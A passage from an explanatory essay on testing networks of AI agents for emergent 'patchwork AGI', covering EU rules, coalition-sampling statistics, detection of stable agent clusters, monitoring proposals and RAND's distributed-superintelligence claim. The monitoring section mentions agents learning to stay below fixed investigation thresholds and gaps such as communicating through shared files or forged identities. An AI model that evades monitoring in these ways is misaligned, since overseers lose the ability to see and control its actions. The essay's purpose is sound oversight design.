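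Even in a network of smaller models, the provider of any general-purpose model has to produce technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Compressing a large general-purpose model into a smaller one doesn't remove these duties (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It could designate a model at the centre of a dangerous network, but the designation would apply only to that model.

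### Signs of a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. They would check whether, in enough domains, coalitions of agents solve tasks that no member can solve alone. They would also measure how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities and look for stable groups of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

Testers looking for joint abilities first have to show that the members fail alone, which takes many attempts. An agent that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of solving a task, at least one of them will solve it about 65% of the time without any communication. Working alone, the members therefore need as many attempts as the coalition's computing budget would allow. Testers also have to choose the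 domains and decide how many are enough, which brings back the problem of weighting different abilities.

The number of possible coalitions is a bigger obstacle. A network of 100 agents contains about 75 million possible teams of five, even before a tester considers who reports to whom. If the agents belong to six types, and agents of the same type are interchangeable, there are just 252. Testers can also start with teams that have already worked together, according to activity logs. Or they can let the best available orchestrator choose from all 100 agents, though if it fails, a better orchestrator might still succeed.

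Random sampling helps if the ability is fairly common. If one team in a hundred has it, a random sample of 300 teams has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one team in a million has it, the sample will almost certainly miss it. After finding a successful team of five, a tester can see who is essential in five tests by removing one member at a time. Testing every smaller team drawn from those five members would take thirty.

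A laboratory can measure how fast a network gains new joint abilities only if the amount of testing stays the same. Trying ten times as many coalitions this month will probably reveal more abilities even if the network hasn't changed. The tasks should stay the same too, since an examiner can count "writing a financial report" as one new ability or as twenty.

A network's collective gain, the number of tasks its members can solve only together, can fall even when the network loses no ability. Suppose coalitions solve 40 tasks that no member can solve alone, and then one member improves enough to solve 30 of them by itself. The collective gain falls from 40 to 10, although the network can still solve all 40 tasks. Testers therefore have to track the network's total ability as well as its collective gain.

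To look for stable groups, an investigator can draw the network as a graph, with agents as points and the messages between them as lines. If the same five agents send 90% of their messages to one another for two months, they form a stable core. Such a core is easy to find in complete logs and is a place to test for unusual ability, but it isn't evidence of that ability, since the agents may only be processing invoices. An investigator may also miss a core if its agents share information through a common file instead of messages, or if its members change while the core persists. Tomašev and colleagues note that operators can copy, delete and restart agents, and that agents can create helpers or act through others.

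The operator of an agent platform can best observe these signs, because it can record who sends what to whom. A model developer can see requests to its own models but often not what other companies' models do with the answers. When people run open models on their own computers, outsiders may see nothing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose giving each agent a permanent cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner, and keeping tamper-proof records of its actions. They concede that people can copy or forge identities and that monitoring every interaction may cost too much, according to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*.

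Agents may also learn to stay just below any fixed limit that triggers an investigation. Tomašev and colleagues propose changing the limits and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do with some of their checks. Secret limits are harder to evade, but they also make it harder for outsiders to verify that the monitoring works.

### Whether a distributed superintelligence already exists

In October 2026, RAND went much further than Tomašev and colleagues. It claimed that "a distributed superintelligence is already here" because models and agents together have capabilities no single model has.

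A million chatbots that each answer their own user do not form a collective, so they cannot produce a collective gain. Even a group of agents that interact may gain only in the range of tasks it covers. A translation program and a chess program can together do more kinds of tasks than either can alone. If a wider range of tasks counts as collective gain, RAND is right that the ecosystem has capabilities no single model has, but the same is true of any collection of different programs.

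Superintelligence requires much more than a positive gain, since a team can beat its best member by ten points and still do worse than one human expert. Genewein and colleagues define it as outperforming large groups of human experts, and *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article on an essay by Tim Genewein, adds that the comparison concerns tasks that take people years. To support its claim under this definition, RAND would need to identify such tasks and show that the existing ecosystem does them better than such groups.

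The available evidence suggests that adding agents does not by itself make a system much more intelligent. In the Superminds Test, a network of more than two million agents left almost all the questions unanswered. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing group of agents has all the properties of a real society. Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel often speeds up work, but gains on harder problems quickly diminish. He admits that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change the result.

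RAND's policy argument applies even if no distributed superintelligence exists. RAND emphasises that AI systems are fast, easy to copy and inexpensive to run, and that open models are already beyond the control of the leading laboratories. A hundred thousand separate agents that each send fraudulent messages could do enormous harm even if they were no more capable together than alone. Governments therefore have reason to look beyond the most advanced models.

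### The case for testing single models

If a laboratory publishes the model's version, the settings and the harness, someone else can repeat a single-model test and look for mistakes. But a result from an open network of agents may be impossible to reproduce a week later, because some will have left and others will have changed.

Testing one model also makes clear who should act on the result. If a model fails a safety test, its developer can retrain it or delay its release. In a network, harm may result from decisions by a model developer, an orchestrator's operator and a dozen agent owners. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity. Neely argues that any organisation using agents should name one executive responsible for the whole system as well as the model inside it. That would work for a company's own team of agents,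 but an open network has no such executive.

The strongest argument for testing models is that a better model usually makes a better system. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Astra scored nearly 100% and Sol 38.3%. The second comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra a different set, but it suggests that a good harness does not make up for a weak model. Regulators also have fewer models than networks to inspect. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the computation threshold targets the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop.

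These are good reasons to test every powerful model, but they don't justify testing it in only one harness or ignoring teams of agents. The ARC-AGI-3 case shows how much a test with a minimal harness can understate what a user might achieve. When a company sells a fixed team of agents as a product, a tester can repeat the trials and knows who is responsible, so the usual objections to testing networks don't apply.

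### Reporting score, profile and gain together

A fuller report on a system would combine an overall score, such as the Epoch index, with the capability profile and the collective gain. The table gives an invented example for one model and a team of its copies. The single agent in the third column has the same tools and computing budget as the team.

| Domain | Model, common harness | Model, best harness | Team | Gain over the single agent |
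|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 55 | 70 | 79 | +9 |
| Law | 66 | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Planning | 38 | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| Reading images | 49 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Average | 52 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

A bank that needs financial analysis should consider using the team, while a company that needs plans should use one agent. Readers of a report that gave only averages would miss this difference, because the average gain from using the team is zero. The better of the two harnesses improves planning by 22 points but hardly affects the reading of images. A regulator concerned about dangerous financial advice would start with the score of 79, because it is the highest available in that domain.

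The report should also give the model's version, the tools, the number of attempts, the cost, and who is responsible for the system. Its results apply only to the arrangement the testers used, so a new orchestrator or an important new tool is a reason to test again. For an open network, the report would have to describe a sample of coalitions and how the testers chose them. It could give a minimum for what the network can do, but not a maximum.
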